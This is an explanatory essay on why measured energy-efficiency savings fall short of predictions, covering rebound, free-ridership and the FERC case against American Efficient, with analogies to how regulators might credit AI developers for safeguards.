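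The result is close to a net reduction. A household in the control group could still replace a broken furnace at its own expense, and the comparison would exclude that saving from the programme's effect. The model predicts savings relative to a house that stays unchanged, so free-ridership may explain some of the gap between the predicted and measured savings.

### What Michigan households saved

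The average cost of the work in these homes was $4,585. The table compares the model's predictions with the experimental results.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year | 56 MMBtu | 17 MMBtu |
| Value per year | $653 | $233 |
| Lifetime value, discounted at 3 percent a year | $9,810 | $2,920 |

The model uses a discount rate of 3 percent, so a dollar saved next year counts as about 3 percent less than a dollar today. Fowlie and colleagues prefer 6 percent, which lowers the lifetime value of the measured savings to $2,349, about half the cost. Households saved 36 percent as much money as predicted but only 31 percent as much energy, because electricity savings came closer to the prediction than gas savings did, and electricity costs more per unit of energy.

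The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range of roughly 4 to 36 percent of a home's energy use. But even the top of that range, about 32 MMBtu a year, is less than 60 percent of the predicted savings. The researchers also compared weatherized homes with those of applicants who were still waiting, a non-random comparison that gave savings of 8 to 10 percent. Some of these homes heated with propane, oil or wood, so their gas and electricity bills don't show all their savings.

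Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram's *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, reported predicted savings roughly 2.5 times the actual savings, while the 2018 article reports more than three times. The ratio rose mainly because the average prediction increased from 43.7 to 56 MMBtu, while the measured saving hardly changed, from 17.2 to 17 MMBtu.

The higher figure seems to fit the audit records better. According to an appendix to the 2015 paper, the average prediction was 55.4 MMBtu for weatherized homes in the encouraged group and 63.7 for those in the control group. About 15 percent of the homes in the encouraged group would have taken part anyway. Without them, the average is about 54 MMBtu for the households whose savings the experiment measured. The revision barely changed the predicted dollar savings, which were $651 a year in the first version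 and $653 in the second.

The researchers could explain only part of the gap. The model's estimate of how much gas the homes used before the work was more than 25 percent too high. If the model had been right about the percentage saved, that error alone would still have left households with nearly 80 percent of the predicted savings. The winters were colder than average, which should have raised the savings. A survey of indoor temperatures found no clear evidence that families were using the savings to keep their homes warmer.

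### How the Illinois study divides the gap

Christensen and colleagues obtained energy bills for more than 9,800 homes that the same federal programme had weatherized in Illinois between 2009 and 2016. Homes had not been randomly assigned to receive the work, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model on bills from before the work to estimate how much energy each home would have used without weatherization. They used homes still waiting for the work to see how consumption was changing for other reasons.

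This method works if the date of the work is unrelated to other changes in a household's energy use. That is plausible, because households had little control over the wait, which ranged from less than 20 days to more than a year. The method still provides weaker evidence than an experiment. The engineering model had predicted savings of about 29 percent, but the homes saved about 15 percent.

The researchers then estimated how much of the gap would disappear under three hypothetical changes:

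| Explanation | Hypothetical change | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Spending on the five main improvements no longer widens the gap | Up to 41% |
| Workmanship | Every contractor performs as well as the top 5 percent | Up to 43% |
| Behaviour | Households keep their homes no warmer than before | Up to 6% |

These figures are upper limits, not shares of a single total. For example, a contractor who leaves part of a wall empty could contribute to both the first and the second. The researchers looked for this kind of overlap in wall insulation and found only a small amount.

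Most of the model error came from wall insulation. The gap was 13 to 20 percentage points wider in homes where the programme spent more than $300 on walls than in similar homes where it spent nothing. Fewer than a third of homes had this work, yet it accounted for 26 to 34 percent of the overall gap. This may be because auditors can't easily see what is already inside a wall.

The workmanship figure depends heavily on the standard. If every contractor matched the top quarter instead of the top 5 percent, the gap would shrink by only 16 percent. To separate skill from luck, the researchers predicted each contractor's results from the previous year's. In Michigan, Fowlie and colleagues found no link between savings and contractors' experience, but their data on experience were limited, and an experienced contractor isn't necessarily a careful one.

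The estimate for behaviour is less direct because Christensen and colleagues had no indoor temperatures for the Illinois homes. They relied instead on a national study in which weatherized homes became about 0.3°F warmer, and tested increases of up to 0.6°F.

A regulator would need to correct for each of these causes differently. It could lower the credit for wall insulation until the model improves, and address poor workmanship through inspections or payments tied to results. Applying the same deduction to every prediction would give careful contractors too little credit and careless ones too much.

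Realization rates vary between programmes, which is another reason not to apply a flat deduction. Christensen and colleagues list rates of 58 percent for a utility programme in Wisconsin, 73 percent for insulation and air sealing in Massachusetts, and 38 percent for Michigan. The Michigan figure is closer to the one in the 2015 working paper than to the one in the final article. The Wisconsin figure is also uncertain, since Fowlie and colleagues report that natural gas savings there were only 29 percent of the prediction. If a regulator credited half of every prediction, Michigan would get about 60 percent too much credit and Massachusetts nearly a third too little.

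### The objections from weatherization experts

The 2015 paper attracted wide press coverage and much criticism. Martin Holladay, an editor at Green Building Advisor, a website for builders, objected in *Is Weatherization Cost-Effective?* that newspapers had drawn sweeping conclusions from the work of five local agencies in Michigan. The experiment covered only two of them, and the researchers had chosen fairly dense neighbourhoods where most homes used gas heating. The agencies' work also took place during a rush to spend federal stimulus money, as national funding for the programme rose from $450 million in 2009 to almost $5 billion for the 2011–2012 programme years.

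This is a good reason not to apply the 31 percent figure elsewhere, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models overestimate savings. The Illinois data cover 34 agencies and several years after the stimulus, and homes there still saved only about half of what the model predicted. The programme's own evaluators had reported shortfalls since the early 1990s, which supports Holladay's complaint that the economists presented a familiar subject as new.

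Holladay also wrote that the paper did not clearly disclose how many weatherized houses it analysed. The numbers are in its tables. The sample had more than 30,000 households, but only 436 homes in the encouraged group and 180 in the control group were weatherized, which is why the estimate of savings is so imprecise.

Another reader of Green Building Advisor recalculated the lifetime savings with a longer lifespan for the work and a lower discount rate, and concluded that the programme paid for itself. Savings of $233 a year come to $4,660 over 20 years with no discounting, slightly more than the cost, but to about $4,060 over 25 years at a 3 percent discount rate, slightly less than the cost. Neither the lifespan nor the discount rate affects the realization rate, which compares predicted annual energy savings with measured annual savings.

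A warmer, less draughty home may prevent illness, and the Department of Energy's evaluation valued the deaths avoided at nearly $5,000 per home. Fowlie and colleagues rejected this estimate because it relied on a survey question about needing medical care when the home was too cold or too hot, and on a series of assumptions linking the answers to deaths. They added that the evaluation left out any harm from the higher levels of radon and formaldehyde found in weatherized homes.

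Their criticism undermines the $5,000 figure, but it doesn't show that the health benefit is zero. If savings are discounted at 3 percent, a health benefit of about $1,700 per home would cover the rest of the cost. The programme could therefore be worth its cost to society even though the energy predictions were far too high. In Illinois, about 42 percent of homes saved enough energy to justify the spending, even without counting health benefits. A regulator crediting energy savings should still count only the energy, and assess any health benefit on its own evidence.

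A former weatherization trainer described a more basic problem in the comments on Holladay's article. Staff in his state used past bills to decide who qualified, but never checked the bills after the work was done. Without that check, nobody in the programme would learn that a prediction was wrong or that one crew did better work than another.

### When the first trials are unusually successful

Even an accurate trial result may not predict savings elsewhere if the places that agree to a trial differ from those that adopt the programme later. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied this problem using 111 trials run with Opower, a company that works with utilities to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The trials covered 8.6 million households. The utilities chose at random which households would get the letters, so each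 trial gave a sound estimate for its own site. Even with detailed household data, predictions based on the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101.

Allcott calls this site selection bias. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also tended to start with customers who used a lot of energy.

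Suppose the letters cut energy use by 2 percent in keen towns and 1 percent in others. If 8 of the first 10 towns are keen, the average saving in the early trials is 1.8 percent. If only 3 in 10 towns are keen nationally, the average across all towns of similar size is 1.3 percent. Adding more households in the first 10 towns would make the 1.8 percent estimate more precise but no closer to 1.3 percent.

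Random assignment was still worthwhile. According to a World Bank blog post, Allcott had earlier found that evaluations without random assignment were much more misleading than the first 10 trials. According to the same post, microfinance lenders that take part in randomised trials also differ from lenders in general, including in their default rates.

### From a developer's test to all users

An AI developer's test before release is much like the energy model's prediction. If a filter stops 90 percent of harmful requests in the test, but misuse falls by only 45 percent once every user has the filter, the realization rate is 0.5. As in Illinois, the shortfall could have several causes. The test requests may not resemble real ones, businesses that build products on the model may configure the filter badly, or users may change their behaviour. A trial among volunteers or long-standing customers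 could also overstate the effect on everyone else, as the first Opower sites did.

Random encouragement could help evaluate optional safeguards such as parental controls. The developer would prompt a random group of users to switch the setting on and then compare everyone in that group with everyone else. But serious harms are rare. Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, the setting halves the risk, and prompting raises its use by 5 percentage points. Among 100,000 users, the developer would expect 10 cases without prompting and 9.75 with it. A study with groups of this size could not realistically detect that difference.

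The parallel is weak in other ways too. A developer can often switch a safeguard on for randomly chosen users, a more direct test than was possible in Michigan, although withholding protection against severe harm may be unacceptable. A developer's test may also err in the opposite direction from the energy models. If the developer hires attackers more skilled than most people who misuse the product, the filter may do better in ordinary use than in the test. The rates of 31 and 51 percent therefore cannot be used to estimate how much to deduct from an AI developer's claim.

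The biggest difference is that a developer's log is less independent than a energy meter. The researchers in Michigan and Illinois could check the predictions because gas and electricity meters recorded consumption whether or not the insulation worked. If users learn to disguise their requests to an AI system, the number in the developer's log will fall even if the harm does not.

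## Appliance replacement in Mexico

In Michigan and Illinois, researchers found little sign that households used their savings to keep their homes warmer. Behaviour may have mattered more in Mexico, where the government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners between 2009 and 2012. In *Cash for Coolers*, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) found that a new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8 percent, about a quarter of the predicted saving, and that a new air conditioner increased it.

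Rebound is one explanation, but the new appliances also differed from the old ones in size and features, and some of the old ones may hardly have been running.

### The subsidy and the electricity bills

*The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2012), an earlier version of the study, describes the programme. A household had to hand over a working appliance at least ten years old and buy a new one of the same type that exceeded Mexico's efficiency standard by at least 5 percent. The shop took the old appliance away for dismantling. Households that used little electricity received about $140, those with medium use about $80, and heavy users could get only a cheap loan. More than 90 percent of the replacements were refrigerators.

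The researchers had two years of bills for more than 25 million homes, including about 957,000 that took part. Because households had chosen to join, the researchers compared them with several groups, including participants who had not yet replaced an appliance and a random sample of non-participants. They also used account numbers, which follow the meter readers' routes, to find non-participants living close by, often next door. For the closest match, they chose the one of each participant's ten nearest non-participants whose past electricity use was most similar.

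The estimated saving from replacing a refrigerator ranged from about 9 to 12.5 kWh a month, depending on the comparison. Participants' electricity use was almost flat in the year before the new refrigerator arrived and then fell sharply, while their neighbours' use showed no such drop. Households cutting back for other reasons would probably have shown a more gradual decline.

The table compares the results with predictions from a 2009 World Bank study.

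| | Predicted saving (kWh per year) | Measured saving (kWh per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 481 | 134 |
| Air conditioner | 1,200 | −92 |

The realization rate was 0.28 for refrigerators and below zero for air conditioners, because replacing air conditioners increased electricity use. The increase came in the warmer half of the year and was about 15 kWh a month. Under another forecast, replacing a refrigerator would save 315 kWh, which would give a realization rate of 0.43, so the size of the shortfall depends partly on which forecast a regulator uses.

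Free-ridership was unusually hard to assess. Mexico's appliance industry association estimated that about 60 percent of the subsidised refrigerators were additional sales, so the other 40 percent of buyers would have bought one anyway. But some of those buyers would have sold their old refrigerator to another family, who would have kept using it. By destroying the old refrigerators, the programme may have saved electricity in homes that never took part, and deducting all 40 percent would leave out those savings.

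Davis and colleagues estimated that the programme cost about 30 cents per kWh saved, at a time when Mexican households paid less than 10 cents per kWh on average. They assumed that the programme brought each replacement forward by five years. If it brought each one forward by ten years, the estimated cost falls to 17 cents per kWh.

### Why the savings fell short

An efficient air conditioner makes each hour of cooling cheaper, so a family that used to run the old one only on the hottest nights may run the new one more often. This extra use is the only part of the shortfall that counts as rebound in the strict sense. It can't explain much of the refrigerator result, because most households leave their refrigerators plugged in all day.

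Some of the new appliances were also bigger or had more features. The rules required new refrigerators to be no larger than 13 cubic feet and no more than 2 cubic feet larger than the old one, but left enforcement to the shops. Each extra cubic foot adds about 10 kWh a year, and a through-the-door ice dispenser adds about 80 kWh. A refrigerator with 2 extra cubic feet and an ice dispenser would therefore use about 100 kWh more a year, which is less than a third of the 347 kWh shortfall.

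Other households may have handed in appliances that barely worked. Suppose a new refrigerator uses 370 kWh a year, roughly what the rules allowed, and replacing a working old one saves the predicted 481 kWh. If the old one was already switched off, the household's use rises by 370 kWh instead. If one in five old refrigerators was switched off, the average saving falls to about 311 kWh. To explain the whole shortfall, about 40 percent would have to have been switched off, which seems too many for this to be the only cause.

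The programme also replaced few very old appliances. The average refrigerator was 13 years old, and only a tenth were 20 or older. The largest subsidies went to households with low electricity use, which tended to exclude those with the most wasteful appliances.

Davis and colleagues did not measure these causes separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A regulator that treated the whole gap as rebound would estimate rebound at 72 percent for refrigerators and 108 percent for air conditioners. The refrigerator figure is implausible because people rarely switch refrigerators off, and the air conditioner figure may be too high for similar reasons.

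### How large rebound usually is

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, express rebound as the percentage of the predicted saving that people's responses cancel out. Suppose a family's air conditioner uses 1,000 kWh a year and a new one would use 700 kWh for the same amount of cooling, a predicted saving of 300 kWh. If the family runs the new one about 9 percent longer, the extra use is 60 kWh and the saving falls to 240 kWh. The rebound is 60 divided by 300, or 20 percent. The family would have to run the new one 43 percent longer to cancel the whole saving.

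This is direct rebound, because the extra energy goes to the same activity. Indirect rebound comes from spending the money saved on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. Economy-wide rebound works through markets. If Americans buy more efficient cars, for example, the world oil price falls a little and people elsewhere burn more oil. Cheaper energy services can also help energy-intensive industries grow.

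Most estimates of direct rebound come from studies of how people respond to prices. If driving becomes 10 percent cheaper per mile and people drive 2 percent more, the rebound is about 20 percent. In the studies that Gillingham and colleagues consider most reliable, direct rebound is between 5 and 40 percent, and usually no more than 25. Adding indirect effects brings the usual range to 20 to 40 percent. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that lower prices add another 20 to 30 percent in the oil market, and they guess that the total rarely exceeds 60 percent. The reliable studies mostly cover petrol and household electricity in rich countries over fairly short periods, so they are a weak guide to rebound from air conditioning in Mexico.

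Some writers argue that rebound can exceed 100 percent, so that efficiency increases total energy use. Economists call this backfire. The idea goes back to William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Modern supporters say that efficiency makes the whole economy more productive and that a growing economy needs more energy.

Gillingham and colleagues reply that the rise in both efficiency and energy use over the past century doesn't show that one caused the other. Computer models of the British economy have produced results from negative rebound to massive backfire, depending on their assumptions. How much extra use follows when energy services become cheaper depends largely on how easily firms and households can replace other things with energy. They think that energy mostly complements other goods, which would keep this effect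 small, but they admit that little is known about how efficiency affects innovation. The case against backfire is therefore stronger for a single product than for a whole economy over many decades.

The Mexican result has been attributed to the whole policy, including the subsidy and the changes in the appliances, not just to efficiency. The same problem would arise with AI, because developers often introduce new safeguards together with a more capable model. If misuse then rises, comparing the two models cannot show whether people responded to the safeguards or to the new capabilities.

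### When extra use is a benefit

The family in the example could have run its new air conditioner for the same hours as before and kept the money. It chose more cooling, so the extra cooling was presumably worth at least what it cost the family. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound makes society worse off only if the harm to others, such as pollution, outweighs this private gain.

Household electricity use in Mexico also cost taxpayers money, because households paid, on average, only about half of what their electricity cost to supply. A family might therefore run the air conditioner for cooling that it values at 12 cents per kWh when the electricity costs about 20 cents to supply, and taxpayers would then lose more than the family gains.

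A regulator trying to avoid building a power station would credit the example household with 240 kWh and ignore its comfort. A regulator concerned with welfare would count the same 240 kWh, add the value of the extra cooling and subtract its cost to other people. The second regulator might approve of a programme with high rebound, and would have no reason to discourage extra use whose benefits exceeded its costs.

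### When safer technology leads to more risk

AI developers could respond to better safeguards by taking more risk. Robert Trager and four co-authors study this possibility in their safety–performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive tool and explains it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

In the model, companies compete to build a powerful technology, and each decides how much performance to aim for. Higher performance brings a larger reward if nothing goes wrong, but also makes a disaster more likely. Better safety knowledge makes every level of performance safer, and all the companies have access to it.

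A company will keep raising performance until the risk added by the next improvement outweighs its value to the company. Better safety knowledge lowers that risk, so a company that had stopped may decide to go further. Its rivals have the same reason to go further. If they all do, none gains an advantage over the others, but all give up some of the added safety.

Suppose a developer can release either a cautious or an ambitious version of a system. The ambitious version has a better chance of beating its rivals, and the developer would accept up to 4 percentage points of extra disaster risk for that advantage.

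| Safety knowledge | Risk of cautious version | Risk of ambitious version | Developer's choice | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 6% | Cautious | 1% |
| Halves both risks | 0.5% | 3% | Ambitious | 3% |
| Cuts both risks by 90% | 0.1% | 0.6% | Ambitious | 0.6% |

Halving the risk of each version triples the risk the developer takes. A much larger improvement reduces that risk, even though the developer still switches to the ambitious version. A more reckless developer, willing to accept 10 extra percentage points of risk, would choose the ambitious version from the start, so halving the risks would cut its risk from 6 to 3 percent. Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about companies that have already pushed performance about as far as they can. They have little room to respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, so small safety improvements may help most with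 the least careful companies.

The example exaggerates the danger because the developer has only two options. If the developer could choose among many small steps, it would more often give back part of the improvement, or at worst all of it. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research helps companies build more capable systems than they could before.

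Two related models of races between countries suggest what makes the problem worse. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety improvements can backfire if they persuade rivals to use a powerful version they had considered too dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In the example above, that would push the extra risk the developer will accept above 4 points.

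The argument that rebound benefits people is weaker for AI. A family that runs its air conditioner longer gets most of the benefit and pays much of the cost. An AI developer that takes more risk may offer its users a better product, but many of the people a disaster would harm have no say in the decision.

### Evidence from experiments and newer models

This kind of rebound can occur only if a developer responds to the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied the maximum risk they faced. Unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk. If companies behaved the same way, a safeguard would not make them more reckless, though falling behind a rival might. But people in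 a simple game may not behave like a company with safety staff, lawyers and investors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies and finds that safety audits don't slow the race unless they come with a speed limit. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to about 54 percent, while a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to about 4 percent. These figures depend on the scenario Gan chose. Companies in the model also can't adjust their own safety effort, so the model doesn't test whether they would cut back when safeguards improve. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes another recent model, which suggests that giving companies more resources can sometimes improve safety, particularly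 when there are few competitors, because they can put more into both safety and capability.

None of these works measures what real AI developers did after a safeguard improved. They give a regulator reasons to look for rebound, but they don't establish what percentage to deduct for it.

### Rebound and the baseline

A developer could cause a rebound by releasing a model more widely. In the first section's example, a chatbot's logged misuse fell from 200 cases to 180 while its users doubled, and adjusting the baseline for the extra users gave a reduction of 55 percent. That figure is correct if the extra users would have come without the filter. But if the developer opened the chatbot to more people only because it had the filter, there would still have been about 200 cases without it, so the filter prevented only about 20, or 10 percent.

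The 55 percent figure still describes how much safer each user's access became, and the additional users may benefit from the chatbot. But a regulator concerned with total misuse would credit the developer with only a 10 percent reduction. The regulator would need to know why the number of users grew, and the developer's release plans from before the filter was ready would be useful evidence. The cause would be harder to establish if users changed their behaviour, the way drivers might pay less attention once a car helps with the steering.

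## American Efficient and savings that would have happened anyway

In April 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, ordered American Efficient, a North Carolina company, and five affiliates to pay about $1.1 billion. The company had collected about $500 million for reductions in electricity use linked to lamps and refrigerators. FERC concluded that shoppers would have bought these products anyway. American Efficient denies wrongdoing, and by late July no court had ruled on FERC's findings.

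In California and Mexico, some participants were free riders, and the argument was about what share. According to FERC, though, American Efficient caused none of the savings it sold.

### How a grid operator pays for lower demand

PJM Interconnection manages the electricity grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. It needs enough power stations to cover the hours of highest demand, so it pays for capacity, a commitment to supply electricity in a future year. According to the appeals court judges Henderson and Pan (2026) in *Affirmed Energy, LLC v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, PJM buys these commitments at auction, usually more than three years ahead. PJM estimates how much capacity it will need, and each provider bids the price it would accept. PJM buys until it has enough and pays every successful bidder the same price. Electricity customers pay for this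 through their bills.

An efficient refrigerator lowers the capacity PJM needs, but PJM's forecasts used to take about four years to reflect the change. So from 2009, PJM let companies sell reductions in demand at the auctions, just as power stations sell capacity. A company could offer the same reduction in up to four auctions in a row.

PJM's tariff, the rulebook that FERC approves, required the seller to own the reduction or have a contractual right to control it. The project had to be "designed to achieve" a continuous reduction in electricity use, with equipment more efficient than codes and standards already required. FERC reads "designed to achieve" as requiring additionality, meaning that the project must aim at reductions that would not otherwise occur. Free-ridership is the share of a claimed saving that would have occurred anyway, so if 30 percent is additional, the other 70 percent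 is free-ridership.

The tariff also excluded any reduction that PJM's forecast already included. This became a problem in 2016, when PJM adopted a forecast that accounted for how many homes and businesses had each technology and how efficient it was. Suppose customers would need 120 megawatts (MW), but efficient appliances cut that to 100 MW, and the new forecast is correctly 100 MW. If PJM buys 20 of those 100 MW from efficiency companies, it has only 80 MW of actual supply. PJM prevented this shortage by adding the 20 MW back and buying 120 MW. Customers then paid for 20 MW of efficiency and still needed 100 MW from power stations.

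The extra cost arose even if an efficiency company was honest, because PJM was paying for reductions already included in its baseline. The payments reached $144 million for the 2025/26 delivery year. FERC allowed PJM to stop buying efficiency for later years, and the appeals court upheld the change in February 2026.

### The refrigerator and the 15 cents

American Efficient bought sales data from manufacturers, distributors and retailers. It installed nothing and had no contracts with the people whose electricity use it claimed to reduce. In its summary of the April order, FERC illustrates the method with a refrigerator that Home Depot sold for $10,619.

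When a customer bought the refrigerator, Home Depot recorded the purchase on a data sheet and sent it to American Efficient. American Efficient paid Home Depot 15 cents, about 0.001 percent of the price. Under the contract, this payment bought the refrigerator's "environmental attributes". American Efficient then estimated how much electricity such products would save, combined the estimates and sold the total to PJM as capacity.

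Home Depot did not have to spend the 15 cents on discounting or promoting the refrigerator. The customer was not told that another company was selling the saving, and helped pay for it through their electricity bill.

The savings were also uncertain. In a separate opinion, FERC Commissioner David LaCerte wrote that American Efficient had no way to verify that anyone had installed a product, or to know whether it was more efficient than the one it replaced.

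American Efficient made the same kind of claim for more than a billion items. According to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, the company sold PJM 20,750 MW of capacity over more than ten years for about $465.8 million. PJM paid it another $26.9 million for supposedly delivering more than it had promised during a winter storm in 2022. A second grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), paid it $15.5 million.

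The 20,750 MW is a sum of yearly commitments, which averaged just under 2,000 MW. FERC compares that average to the capacity of almost two nuclear reactors. Spread over a billion items, the payments come to about 50 cents each, so no single purchase would have looked worth investigating.

### What FERC found

The order imposed a $722 million penalty and required the companies to return about $410 million in profits, plus interest, nearly all of it to PJM. FERC gave three grounds and said that each was sufficient without the others:

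- American Efficient did not own or control the reductions it sold. Only the people who bought the appliances could decide whether and how to use them, and they had signed nothing.
- Its programme was not designed to achieve reductions that would not otherwise occur.
- It manipulated the market by misleading PJM about its business, including how little it paid retailers.

Much of the evidence on additionality came from inside the company. In 2018 the executive responsible for finding new partners emailed one of them that "we do not need to provide additionality". In 2021 the company told MISO that it collected the attributes of efficient products, and contrasted this with utility rebates, which encourage people to buy such products. A former policy director testified that the company did not believe it was causing any energy efficiency, and that its former chief executive had privately agreed.

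The company disputes the policy director's account and has called her a "disgruntled employee", according to INDY Week. But the email and the statement to MISO do not depend on her testimony, and both predate FERC's case.

American Efficient later argued that its payments raised retailers' profits on efficient products and so encouraged them to sell more. But it did not require retailers to promote the products, set its payments in proportion to the products' prices, or check whether sales rose, all of which, FERC replied, a company with this aim would have done.

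The clearest evidence came from sales the company called "historicals", which took place before it had any agreement with the seller. In some years they made up about a third of the capacity the company sold in a given market. A payment cannot cause a sale that has already happened, so free-ridership on these sales was 100 percent.

FERC did not estimate how many of the other sales the payments had caused. It asked what the programme was for and whether the company had acted as if it wanted to increase sales. That takes much less work than measuring free-ridership, and here it may have been enough. But a company can try to increase sales and fail, or increase them without trying. Even so, these payments would have been a good bargain only if the accidental effect was large. If 5 percent of the reductions were additional, customers paid 20 times the auction price for each additional reduction.

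### The company's defence

According to Utility Dive, American Efficient says that PJM reviewed and approved its participation more than 30 times in ten years, based on detailed submissions. Its subsidiary Affirmed Energy says in its *Application for Extension of Time to File Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that such payments help create incentives to sell efficient products, and that it invested about $50 million in the reductions it first sold for 2023/24 and 2024/25.

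The approvals are relevant to whether the company meant to deceive anyone, and they reflect poorly on PJM's reviews, but they are much weaker evidence that the payments caused savings. FERC also found that PJM had approved the company without knowing some important facts. American Efficient had not told PJM that ISO New England, a third grid operator, had disqualified the company after deciding that its programme provided no discernible benefit, or that MISO had expelled it in 2021.

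A shop deciding which refrigerator to promote would consider what the company pays it for one more sale. If that is 15 cents on a $10,619 refrigerator, the $50 million paid to all retailers hardly matters. The company could have tested its theory by offering higher payments to a random half of the stores and comparing their sales with those of the rest.

FERC's order is not a final judgment. American Efficient chose a procedure under which FERC must sue in federal district court if the company does not pay within 60 days, and the court then considers the facts and the law afresh. The deadline passed in June, and Carolina Journal found no such suit in FERC's public enforcement records as of July 22. In its own lawsuit, which was still pending, the company argues that FERC's process violates its right to a jury trial. A judge refused in November 2025 to halt FERC's case while that suit continued.

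American Efficient filed for bankruptcy on July 18, listing assets of $1 million to $10 million and liabilities of about $1.4 billion. In August PJM asked the bankruptcy court to replace the company's management with a trustee, or at least to appoint an examiner, according to Stretto's *American Efficient* (2026). FERC also holds the affiliates liable, so PJM may recover more than American Efficient itself can pay. Even if FERC wins in court, customers may get back only a small part of the money. California could deduct an overpayment from a company's future payments, but that works only if the company is still in business and due further payments.

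### Estimating free-ridership

Evaluators rarely have an email disclaiming additionality, so they usually have to estimate what share of participants would have acted anyway. The simplest way is to survey them. Evaluators might ask someone who received a refrigerator rebate how likely they would have been to buy the same model without the rebate, and when. A buyer who answers seven out of ten counts as 70 percent a free rider, or perhaps less if they would have bought it a year later.

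The answers can be wrong in either direction. People like to think they make sensible choices without being paid, so they overstate free-ridership. Others are grateful for the rebate, or want it to continue, and give it too much credit. Some don't know what influenced them. If a shop moves efficient refrigerators to the front because of a payment, a customer who buys one may never learn about the payment. Evaluators can ask the shop instead, but the shop has an interest in keeping the money.

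Another approach is to compare sales with those in places that have no programme. Suppose efficient models rise from 40 to 55 percent of refrigerator sales in shops that join, and from 40 to 50 percent in similar shops that don't. The programme seems to have caused 5 of every 55 efficient sales, so if it pays for all 55, free-ridership is about 91 percent. A programme that pays for every sale of an already popular product can easily end up paying mostly for free riders. The estimate depends on the two groups of shops being alike, and a small difference between them can change it a lot. If the outside shops would have reached only 45 percent without a local promotion, the programme caused 10 of every 55 efficient sales instead of 5.

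Eligibility rules sometimes provide a better comparison. Because Mexico's subsidy depended on past electricity use, two nearly identical households on either side of a threshold could receive quite different amounts. If 50 of every 1,000 households just below a threshold take part when offered $140, and 40 of every 1,000 just above it take part when offered $80, about 80 percent of those who received $140 would have taken part for $80.

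Judson Boomhower and Lucas Davis applied this method to the Mexican programme in *A Credible Approach for Measuring Inframarginal Participation in Energy Efficiency Programs* (2014). They found that most households would have taken part for much smaller subsidies, and that about half would have bought the efficient appliance with no subsidy. The appliance industry's estimate implied a somewhat lower share, 40 percent.

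The method is more convincing than a survey because it relies on what people did. But it directly measures only households near a threshold, and it compares one subsidy level with another. Estimating what people would have done with no subsidy requires a further assumption about how participation falls as the subsidy shrinks.

### When an AI developer would have acted anyway

A regulator that rewarded AI developers for safeguards would need to ask which ones they would have adopted without the reward. Developers seem especially likely to adopt three kinds of safeguard anyway.

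A developer may seek credit for a safeguard that the law already requires. In the equivalent case for energy savings, PJM's tariff counted only equipment that exceeded existing standards. Suppose a law requires a filter that stops 80 percent of a type of harmful request, and a developer builds one that stops 90 percent. Under a similar rule, the developer could claim only the extra 10 percentage points. This would be too strict where companies often ignore the law, because some of them would not otherwise have reached 80 percent. A regulator might still refuse to credit compliance, because companies would then gain by waiting for a reward before they obeyed the law.

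If eight of ten comparable developers already use the safeguard, a reasonable starting assumption is that another developer would have had an 80 percent chance of adopting it without the reward, and so would get credit for a fifth of the risk reduction. The developer could try to show that it was less likely than the others to adopt the safeguard, for example with a budget that left it out. The date of the comparison also matters, because some of the eight may have adopted the safeguard in response to the reward.

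Finally, the developer may need the safeguard to sell its product. A bank is unlikely to buy a chatbot that reveals customers' account details, so a developer that wants to sell to banks has to prevent this whether or not the regulator rewards it. Sales contracts and buyers' requirements would be useful evidence of this need, especially if they predate the reward.

The usual ways of estimating free-ridership would work less well for AI. A household answering a survey about its refrigerator has little at stake, but a developer has an obvious reason to say that it acted because of the reward. Few companies develop the most capable models, so a comparison group might contain only two or three. If a reward applied only above a certain number of users, a regulator could compare developers just above and below that number, but there might be no developers that close to it. A company could also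 delay or speed up its growth to end up on the side that benefited it, while a Mexican household could not change how much electricity it had already used.

FERC's question about control also applies to AI. Many companies build products on models that other companies developed. If the model refuses dangerous requests, both its developer and the company selling the product might claim the resulting reduction in risk. Crediting both would count it twice. One way to divide the credit would be to ask who could switch the safeguard off, and to credit the seller only for what it added.

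Safeguards adopted before the scheme began are a harder case than American Efficient's historicals. A new reward can't have caused them, so a strict test would give them no credit. But developers that expected such a scheme would then have a reason to hold back their safeguards until it started, and the most careful companies would get the least credit. The regulator could announce early that it will credit any safeguard adopted after a set date. It would then pay some free riders, but that may be worth it to avoid delaying safeguards.

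### Rewarding a developer and judging safety

Suppose two developers run similar chatbots, each of which would cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year without a filter and 400 with one. The first had already promised its customers a filter. The second had rejected one as too expensive and added it only when a regulator offered a reward. The reward prevented 600 incidents a year at the second company and none at the first, so only the second should receive it. But the two chatbots are equally safe, because the filter blocks the same requests whatever the developer's reason for installing it.

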